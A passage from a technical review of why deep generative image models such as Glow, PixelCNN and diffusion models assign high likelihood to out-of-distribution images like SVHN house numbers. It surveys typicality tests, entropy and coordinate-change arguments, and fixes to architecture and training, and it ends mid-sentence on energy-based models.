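For some dataset pairs, the LID adds little once we know that a likelihood is unusually high. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, reversing the likelihood rule detects SVHN as well as the two-threshold rule does. For the diffusion model trained on CelebA, the reversed rule would score 0.913 against SVHN, compared with 0.747 for the two-threshold rule. The flow trained on EMNIST gives better evidence that the LID helps. Its likelihood barely separates MNIST digits from EMNIST in either direction, but the two-threshold rule scores 0.806.

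Bomatter and colleagues use mass differently, by converting each input to noise with an invertible flow and testing whether the result looks like an ordinary Gaussian sample. The flow preserves probability mass, so an image region with almost no mass corresponds to a noise region with almost none. The outcome depends on the test they choose, because any sufficiently small region of noise has little mass, even where ordinary samples fall.

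### The densest images of diffusion models

The high-density outliers discussed so far came from other data sets. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) instead searches for images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest possible density. The method starts with noise, removes part of it in the usual way, and then looks for the most likely finished image given the partly denoised one.

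They derived an equation that follows this optimum exactly under certain conditions, but each step for a CIFAR-10 image would cost at least 6,000 times as much as an ordinary evaluation of the network. They therefore use an approximation that is exact for Gaussian data. It keeps the usual denoising correction and leaves out the fresh random noise that a sampler normally adds at each step:

$$dy_s=\big(f(s)\,y_s-g^2(s)\,\nabla\log p_s(y_s)\big)\,ds$$

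Here s is the noise level, which decreases to zero, and f and g are fixed functions that describe how the model adds noise. The method is not guaranteed to find the image with the highest density. But on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, its image had a higher density than any of 512 ordinary completions of the same partly denoised image.

The resulting images don't look like ordinary samples. A search that starts from a very noisy image ends with a nearly blank picture. Starting from moderate noise produces something like a cartoon, though the training data contained no cartoons, and starting from low noise produces a blurred photograph. For a model of 256 × 256 photographs of faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and the densest images averaged −4.01. (A negative value is possible because a density can exceed 1.) With 196,608 values per image, this difference is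 a factor of about 10^297,000 in density. Ordinary sampling never returns such images in practice, so the region around them must have an extremely small volume.

Blurring real photographs of faces also raised their likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the correlation between log-density and PNG file size was −97%, meaning that smaller files had higher density. However, six-sevenths of these images had been blurred. Blur both shrinks the file and raises the density, so the correlation among unblurred photographs is probably weaker.

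Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked unaltered CIFAR-10 test images by density, highest first, and by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. Images with smaller files therefore tend to get higher density, even without added blur.

It is less clear whether LID is the reason for this. *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) compared PNG size with log-density and with FLIPD, a newer estimator of LID, in a model trained on 512 × 512 ImageNet photographs. Lower log-density correlated with larger file size, by up to 84% at an intermediate noise level, while the correlation for FLIPD reached only 29%. FLIPD may estimate LID poorly. File size may also reflect how widely an image can vary in each direction, whereas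 LID counts only the number of directions.

If a simple image lies in a thin region of high density, a small disturbance should also push it out. Lu and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise to house numbers and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The reported change in pixel variance implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels. The noisy house numbers fell below the CIFAR-10 images in likelihood. This fits the explanation, but some of the drop would occur with any model, because noise of that strength alone requires an average of about 2.75 bits per dimension, more than the 2.389 that the 2018 Glow gave clean house numbers.

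### Why the mass lands on these outliers

Small volume makes the reversal possible, but it does not explain why the misplaced mass ends up on images of house numbers. If the model spread that mass evenly over all possible images, each would get a density equivalent to at least 8 bits per dimension, far lower than the density of CIFAR-10 photographs, at about 3.5. The mass must therefore be concentrated in particular places for the reversal to occur. In the two-box example, the inlier box has more than 10¹⁴⁰ times the volume of the outlier box. If errors fell at random, they would have almost no chance of landing on images that researchers had collected for another purpose.

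Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this could seem an unbelievable coincidence. They cite earlier evidence that flows respond strongly to local image features, which different data sets share, and suggest that other models behave similarly. The cartoons and blurs make the coincidence less surprising because they suggest that models give high density to many kinds of simple image, including some that appear in no data set. But they don't explain why training would have this effect.

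Small volume also doesn't predict which simple outliers will receive high density. After training on Fashion-MNIST, the flow assigned higher density to Omniglot characters than to clothing, but the diffusion model correctly assigned them lower density. The outliers have the same volume for both models, so the difference must come from the models or their training.

### Whether this counts as poor fit

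Zhang and colleagues attribute the high densities to estimation error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of such images should be zero and a model that assigns them a high density is wrong. They admit that this assumption is untestable and that the misplaced mass could be so small that the model is otherwise nearly perfect, though the bias might affect more than a negligible share of images.

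They support this with an experiment on PixelCNN++, trained on Fashion-MNIST with MNIST digits as outliers. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.097. They then trained the same architecture to raise the likelihood of clothing while lowering that of digits, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. The architecture can therefore exclude the digits with little loss of likelihood on clothing, but maximum likelihood training on clothing alone does not find that solution. This method is limited as a practical detector because it needs examples of the outliers in advance.

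Kamkari and colleagues agree that the true density on house numbers should be close to zero, but they reject poor fit as the explanation. Their main evidence comes from replacing the held-out inliers with the model's own samples. Those samples follow the model's distribution by construction, so a mismatch with the training data can't explain why they get low likelihoods. Yet using them makes the reversal worse, lowering the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 flow against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.014. The two-threshold rule raises it to 0.950. High density with little mass is therefore a property of the learned distribution.

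But the same test shows that the models fit imperfectly. A flow trained on MNIST separates held-out digits from clothing with an AUROC of 1.000. When its own samples replace the held-out digits, the AUROC drops to 0.007. If the flow matched the data exactly, its samples and the held-out digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods, and the two AUROCs would be equal.

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure fit. The model in the two-box example is almost exact by average log-likelihood but badly wrong in its density at an outlier, which is what a likelihood detector uses. The choice of measure matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues' view suggests changing how models train, while Kamkari and colleagues keep the trained model and add a second measurement.

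Krusinga and colleagues take a third position, arguing that the estimated densities are often accurate even for unusual images, and that the true density of natural images is high in places where such images seldom occur. If they are right, even a perfect density model would give some outliers a high likelihood.

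## Would an exact density model detect these outliers?

If a model matched the true inlier density at every point and still assigned higher density to house numbers than to photographs, the fault would lie in the thresholding rule, not the model. This can explain the reversal only if three premises hold. The true inlier density must be above zero at the outliers, it must be higher there than at most inliers, and trained models must have learned this ordering from the data rather than produced it through their own errors.

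### A peak that samples never reach

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, illustrate the idea with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of values in an MNIST image. Its density is highest at the origin, but a sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 784 independent terms that average 1, so nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius √784 = 28. The chance that a sample lands within distance 1 of the origin is about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶. A test that rejects only low-density points would still accept the origin, because the log-density there is 392 nats, or about 20 standard deviations, above the samples' average. The example involves no training, so estimation error cannot explain this failure.

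Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave in the same way. A Gaussian centred on a uniform grey image, for example, generates noisy images and never a grey one. They suggested accepting an input only if it belongs to the model's typical set:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-\mathbb H(p)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

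Here H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's samples. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, the left side equals ½|d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²|, so the typical set is a thin shell around the sphere of radius σ√d. The rule rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low.

In some distributions, however, samples do not gather around the average log-density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, know of such guarantees only for special cases, such as log-concave densities (which have a single peak), and not for image distributions in general. For example, a distribution could have half its mass spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional box and half over a separate box half as wide in every dimension. The two log-densities would differ by about 2,129 nats, so every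 sample would be about 1,065 nats from the average. A collection that mixes plain and detailed photographs could have a milder form of this problem.

### Narrow data inside broad data

The Gaussian example shows that an exact model can fail, but not that house numbers lie near a peak of the CIFAR-10 density. In their 2018 study, Nalisnick and colleagues offered a reason to expect this. They approximated the model's log-density by a quadratic around the mean image x₀, which they took to be the same for both data sets. The average log-density of outliers from a distribution q then exceeds that of the inliers by about

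$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

where the Σs are covariance matrices. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction around the mean, data with less variance get a higher average. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

They worked out the gap for a constant-volume Glow, a version that stretches space by the same factor everywhere:

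$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's total variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. σ² is the variance of the noise, and the αs depend on the model's weights. The gap is positive for practically any weights, and a trained constant-volume Glow did give SVHN the higher likelihood.

The approximation is rough, since it holds only near the mean and the two means differ by up to about 38 brightness levels. More seriously, it predicts the same ranking whatever the model learns. If the approximation is right, this family of models can hardly rank the two data sets any other way, so its ranking is not evidence of how the true density ranks them.

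The quadratic is exact for a single Gaussian. Wang and colleagues fitted one to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, so the reversal is not limited to deep networks. But a Gaussian models photographs poorly, and its errors are no better evidence about the true density than a deep network's. Just and Ghosal's Gaussian scored 1.0 on the same pair, which strengthens the suspicion that image preparation affected their result.

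### Testing batches for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues based an outlier test on the typical set, for batches of inputs from a common source. The test flags a batch if its average log-likelihood is too far above or below the average over the training images. To set the limit, they drew 50 random batches from 5,000 held-out inliers and took the 99th percentile of the differences. The table shows the share of outlier batches that the test caught with Glow. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of inlier batches.

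| Training data / outliers | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet / SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

Much of this success comes from averaging, because the average of 25 likelihoods varies only a fifth as much as a single one. A t-test for a difference in mean likelihood did about as well, detecting 44% of two-image SVHN batches when the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

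The test fails when outliers and inliers have similar likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, even with 25 images per batch. With a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did, so no threshold on that difference could reject the CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting the faces.

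### Judging one image at a time

Most applications need to decide whether a single input is an outlier. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary likelihood rule with a two-sided rule, which flags any image whose likelihood is far from the inliers' median, and with a new white-noise test.

The white-noise test does not use density. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, and the test examines the prediction errors, scaled to have equal variance. For inliers, the errors of an exact predictor are uncorrelated. For outliers, some structure remains, such as the outline of a face in the errors of a model trained on CIFAR-10. With ρ̂_l as the correlation between errors l positions apart in a sequence of d values, the score is

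$$Q=d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

where the sum covers only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image. A high score suggests an outlier. The deep version takes its predictions from PixelCNN++ or the related PixelSNAIL. The linear version predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, which is equivalent to fitting a single Gaussian.

| Training data / outliers | Deep model, likelihood | Deep model, two-sided | Deep model, white noise | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, two-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
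|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet / SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

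The two-sided rule detects house numbers much better than the ordinary rule but does worse on CIFAR-10 against faces. Kim and Yoon found the same trade-off with ResFlow, where a typicality score raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.887 on house numbers and lowered it from 0.635 to 0.363 on faces.

Wang and colleagues take the white-noise results as a sign that models can contain the information needed to reject these outliers even when their likelihoods are misleading. But the test needs only good predictions of average pixel values, so the results don't show that the learned density is accurate. The linear version also beats the deep one on five of the six pairs, so low-level texture is enough to tell these data sets apart. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, excluding classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, the deep version scored 0.58 and the linear one 0.60. A linear version applied to a VAE's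 reconstruction errors scored 0.84.

With a flow, we can also check typicality in the noise. An exact flow would turn CIFAR-10 images into Gaussian noise at an average distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Choi and colleagues found that their Glow models sent CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, so these models were not exact even on their own inliers. Distance from the correct sphere was also an unreliable outlier score in Kim and Yoon's tests, with an AUROC of 0.934 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.006 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST.

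Choi and colleagues got better results from WAIC, the average log-likelihood over five models minus its variance across them. This surprised them, because WAIC is also highest at the centre of a Gaussian. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2019, and Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.14 for WAIC with VAEs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### Why exclude the peak?

The usual argument for the typical set is that it is small and contains nearly all the mass. Zhang and colleagues reply that many other sets are also small and contain nearly all the mass. Their example is a long series of independent trials, each with a 75% chance of success. Nearly every series has about 75% successes, so the all-success series is atypical, even though it is the most probable single series. Replacing any one series in the typical set with the all-success series gives a set of the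 same size with slightly more mass. With 100 trials, the all-success series is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the one it replaces.

The same is true of the 784-dimensional Gaussian. About 99.5% of its samples lie between radius 26 and radius 30. Adding the ball inside radius 26 would increase the volume of that region by only about one part in 10⁴⁹. Among all sets with a given probability mass, the set of points above a density threshold always has the smallest volume, so a preference for small sets favours the ordinary likelihood rule.

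A better reason to exclude the peak would be a belief that outliers gather there. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the outlier distribution q is known, the best test thresholds the ratio p(x)/q(x). Thresholding p alone is therefore best when outliers are spread evenly over the space, but another rule can do better if they concentrate near the peak of p.

No rule detects every kind of outlier. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for essentially any score of a single input, some outlier distribution has exactly the same distribution of scores as the inliers, even if the score uses the true density. For example, suppose each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is moved onto a diagonal line, at the same distance from the origin. The moved points all lie on one line, unlike the inliers, but each has the same density under the Gaussian as before. Both the likelihood rule and the typicality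 test therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. The proof doesn't establish how the true density ranks house numbers.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that whether an object is an outlier should not depend on how it is recorded. Density violates this principle because an invertible map to new coordinates lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together, as in a flow's likelihood formula.

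If we replace each x with the probability that a sample is smaller than x, the two clusters at −3 and +3 spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere in that range. The outlier at 0 moves to 0.5 and has the same density as every inlier. The typicality test also fails, since every point now has exactly the average log-density.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that the order can be changed at will when the true density is positive throughout a convex space. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at x equals s(x). It is enough to replace the last coordinate by

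$$\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

and leave the others alone. In two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of one inlier and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that a flow's noise is Gaussian therefore does not determine which images land near its centre.

They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels spread over a range of colours with 1,000 times the volume of the white range, so the two densities are equal. The dark grey has a tenth of that density, so an exact model flags only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

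This argument depends on the first premise, that the true density is positive at the outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make the density positive everywhere.

A positive density can still be far too small to cause a reversal. Suppose a house-number image has a root-mean-square difference of at least 10 brightness levels from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The log-density at that image would be more than 100,000 nats below the average for noisy photographs. A change of coordinates could reverse the order, but it would have to distort volumes enormously. The proof also does not apply directly to models of whole-number pixels, such as PixelCNN, because relabelling discrete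 images does not change their probabilities.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because both change by the same factor. But the ratio requires a second distribution, and choosing one amounts to guessing how the outliers are distributed. That need fits the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that p(x) measures something other than whether x is an outlier.

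### What entropy can explain

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by the low entropy of simple images. For outliers from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\mathbb H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The same identity holds for the inlier distribution P, so outliers get a higher average log-likelihood than inliers whenever H(Q) + KL(Q‖p_θ) is less than H(P) + KL(P‖p_θ). If the model is exact, KL(P‖p_θ) is zero, but this can still happen when Q has much lower entropy than P.

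In the 2018 Glow results, house numbers (SVHN) averaged 2.389 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10, which is the sum of their entropy and the divergence. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 on the same images, so their entropy is at most about 2.057. The divergence must then be at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. For house numbers to have a likelihood as low as that of held-out CIFAR-10 images, which averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, the divergence would have to be at least 4,322 bits per image.

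If P and Q have disjoint supports, an exact model has zero density wherever Q has mass. The divergence is then infinite, and the outliers' average log-likelihood is minus infinity however low their entropy. Low entropy can therefore explain the reversal only if the supports overlap or the model assigns density outside P's support. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived their explanation for distributions with the same support. They acknowledge that, if the supports are disjoint, the finite likelihoods seen in practice suggest that poor model fit is part of the problem.

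The identity also holds for every model, so we cannot use it to determine which of these is the case. When Zhang and colleagues corrected PixelCNN++'s ranking by training it against digits, the entropies of the digits and the clothing stayed the same, so the correction came entirely from changes in the divergences.

### Raising entropy with noise

Kim and Yoon tried to correct the order by raising the entropy of the outliers. They proved that, if the outliers receive Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the inliers' average log-likelihood exceeds theirs by at least

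$$\frac d2\log\!\left(e^{2\mathbb H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-\mathbb H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

They then added noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC came close to 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. The noise probably also raised the divergence between the outliers and the model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy.

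In practice nobody knows which inputs are outliers, so their method, SPEM, adds noise to every input, and more to those that look unfamiliar. A pretrained recognition network compares each input with the training images, and λ is the highest similarity it finds. SPEM then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the input, and ResFlow scores the result. The AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.635 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

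But λ alone scored 0.995 and 0.989 on these pairs, and it equalled or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs in the study. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only noise instead of the image, with the noise strength again set by λ, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.994. The recognition network therefore seems to account for most of the detection, while the flow measures how much noise it receives.

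They do not claim that SPEM beats λ, but they tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less informative. With artificial similarity scores that had an AUROC of 0.76, SPEM reached 0.82 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. The plain likelihood already scores 0.997 on that pair, so the flow would have done better without the artificial scores.

Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects likelihood more than content does. This would be true of an exact model if the supports overlapped, and could also be true of an inexact model that leaks density.

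### Experiments with a known true density

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, but researchers can treat a trained model's density as the true one and draw data from it. Zhang and colleagues did this with a public Glow trained on CIFAR-10, drawing 40,000 images and training a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs (passes through the data). The smaller model fit held-out samples worse, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true model. But it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the likelihood of faces more than that of inliers.

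A wrong model can therefore detect outliers better than the exact one. Zhang and colleagues consider this an implausible consequence of allowing the supports to overlap. The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes it less strange, because the ideal score is a likelihood ratio and an error in p can happen to bring the model's score closer to that ratio. The example also cannot show that the supports of real data distributions overlap, because a Glow model has positive density everywhere.

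Wang and colleagues treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true model and trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of its samples. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's 64 latent values to zero, which moves the latent code towards the centre of its Gaussian and raises the code's log-density by 16 nats on average. The VAE gave these outliers higher likelihoods than the inliers, as intended. PixelCNN++ and the energy-based model also tended to rank the outliers higher, but the energy-based model's scores for the two groups overlapped much more than they should have.

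The same kind of energy-based model, trained on real CIFAR-10 images, had an AUROC of 0.529 against SVHN, far better than most density models. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a higher AUROC need not mean a more accurate density. But they chose outliers that would have high likelihood under the true density, so their experiment does not show that SVHN's house numbers are outliers of this kind.

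### The premise that data cannot settle

The entropy identity shows how small an exception would matter to Zhang and colleagues' untestable assumption that the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at house numbers. Suppose a fraction ε of the CIFAR-10 distribution consisted of images distributed like SVHN. The divergence KL(Q‖P) could then be no more than log(1/ε). If Glow's scores stand in for the two entropies, an exact model would rank house numbers higher on average whenever

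$$\varepsilon>2^{-4322}\approx10^{-1301}.$$

An exact model would detect every house number if ε were zero, but it would tend to assign them higher density than photographs if ε were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No one could tell these two values of ε apart from any collection of photographs.

The answer depends partly on what "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means. If it means pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, it includes no cropped house numbers. If it means whatever the process of collecting and labelling images could have produced, a rare labelling mistake would put the fraction far above 10⁻¹³⁰¹.

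Zhang and colleagues also argue against overlap because, as they proved, every test must make some errors when the supports overlap. But in this example, the false-alarm and miss rates can add up to as little as ε, so a test could still be practically perfect. The likelihood rule would fail even when the overlap is too small to seriously limit other methods.

The third premise, that models have learned the order from the data, is easier to examine. There is only one true density in pixel coordinates, so if two models rank the same images in opposite orders, at least one of those orders is a modelling error. Kamkari and colleagues' flow and diffusion model ranked Omniglot characters and clothing in opposite orders.

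One could test the premise more directly by training models on samples from a known distribution that assigns extremely low density to simple images. If the models still ranked simple images highest, the reversal would have to come from the models or their training. De Bruin's experiments with Gaussian data, where the true density was known, are a small step in this direction. Some outliers in those experiments received abnormal likelihoods. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with realistic images.

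## What training rewards, and why images are affected most

Most of an image's likelihood comes from predicting each pixel from the pixels around it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs, house numbers and handwriting, so a model that learns to predict pixels in one collection can also predict them in another, and it does this best on plain images. This helps explain why models assign high likelihood to simple outliers in particular.

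### How much the neighbours are worth

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel from at most 24 earlier ones, all within three rows and three columns of it. They compared it with an ordinary PixelCNN, which can use every earlier pixel. The table gives bits per dimension, so lower figures mean higher likelihood.

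| Training data | Test images | All earlier pixels | Nearby pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model generates plausible textures but no recognisable objects, yet it scores only 0.13 bits per dimension worse than the ordinary model on CIFAR-10. Under the local model, house numbers score 1.12 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10, so everything the ordinary model learns about the wider layout of photographs closes only about an eighth of the gap. The ordinary model could also have used distant pixels to assign house numbers a lower density, but both models give them 2.13 bits per dimension.

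On Fashion-MNIST, a model that predicts each pixel from only the four adjacent earlier pixels already reaches 3.17 bits per dimension. Extending the range from two pixels away to five improved the result for clothing from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension and worsened it for digits from 1.48 to 1.51. Distant pixels therefore help to tell clothing from digits, but maximum likelihood training gives little reward for using them.

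Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found the same pattern in Glow. They scored images by how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours, and this crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. They also combined pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and its position from the other. The result looks to a person like the image that supplied the positions. But its likelihood had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the positions.

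The training data also made little difference to the ranking of images. Glow models were trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images (80 million small pictures from the web), and the correlation between rankings was above 0.96 for every pair of models. If all these models assign higher likelihood to smoother images, the reversal should appear when the outliers are smoother than the inliers and disappear when the two are swapped, as it does for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

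### What a flow's layers learn

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how this happens in flows made of coupling layers, such as RealNVP and Glow. A coupling layer leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, x_b:

$$y_b=\big(x_b+t(x_a)\big)\,e^{s(x_a)}$$

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s for each value in x_b. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-density, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies what remains of x_b after the shift, and large values have low density under Gaussian noise. A large scale therefore increases the likelihood overall only where −t closely predicts x_b.

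A simplified calculation shows how much better predictions raise the log-density. If the layer's output goes straight to the noise and the typical prediction error is r, each value contributes about s − ½r²e^(2s), apart from a constant. This is largest when e^s = 1/r, where it equals −log r − ½. Halving the error therefore adds 0.69 nats, or one bit, per value. In this setting, the entire 2018 gap of 1.075 bits per dimension would arise if errors on house numbers were 47% as large as errors on photographs.

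RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. After training on Fashion-MNIST, its layers predicted the hidden pixels of digits as well as those of clothing. The scales were largest on backgrounds and other patches of a single colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the missing half poorly, but later layers reconstructed halves of digits almost perfectly, even though the model was trained only on clothing. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. The paper calls this co-adaptation, and it also works on any image with enough structure.

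### Restricting the layers

If these shortcuts cause the reversal, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a mask that makes information pass through several layers before it can return to the part of the image it came from. With this mask, clothing received higher likelihoods than digits on average, but a model trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

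They also passed the information in each coupling layer's network through a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, the narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same. On faces, they reduced the gap but did not reverse it. Reducing the layers' capacity thus improved detection, the opposite of what we would expect if the original flow had too little capacity.

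Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. But the result was a much worse density model, with its score on Fashion-MNIST going from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, a loss of about 1,490 bits per image.

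Another way to remove the shortcuts is to train on features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used a recognition network trained on ImageNet to convert each image to 1,792 features, then trained RealNVP on them. The AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the recognition network had already learned to tell objects apart, so much of the improvement comes from that network.

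### Training the same architecture against chosen outliers

The most direct way to test whether these models lack capacity is to train the same architecture to give chosen outliers a low density. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the average log-density of inliers and lower that of outliers, ignoring any outlier already below a cutoff. For colour images the cutoff was −100,000, whereas a typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a log-density of about −7,400 nats under the 2018 Glow. RealNVP clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and Fashion-MNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair served as the inliers.

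Zhang and colleagues found with PixelCNN++ that excluding the digits lowered the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing by only 12 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. This drop was about a hundredth of the one in the fully connected Glow, where the improvement was smaller. Both averages varied by 6 or 7 nats between training runs, and the extra objective may have slowed the learning of clothing, so excluding digits may in itself lower the log-likelihood by even less than 12 nats.

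Both families therefore contain a suitable solution, but ordinary training does not find it, as the training objective does little to favor it. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that, for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training examples and arbitrarily high values at any chosen outliers. A held-out test would expose their construction because it assigns zero density to most unseen inliers. However, the earlier examples of tiny volumes show that much subtler changes can have the same effect on outliers.

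The experiment does not show that a model would exclude outliers it had never seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, it still assigned similar likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. When they trained it against house numbers instead, it did the same with CIFAR-10 and faces. In each case, the flow learned to reject one collection but did not learn what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from all other images.

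A broader set of training outliers works better. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers. The AUROC of the plain likelihood rose from 0.088 to 0.955 on SVHN and from 0.693 to 0.949 on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes. It also rose from 0.517 to 0.849 on CIFAR-100, but CIFAR-100 was selected from Tiny Images, so the model had already been trained on similar outliers.

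### Models that learn from their own samples

Energy-based models seem to offer a way to lower the density of outliers without collecting any. The gradient of their average negative log-likelihood is

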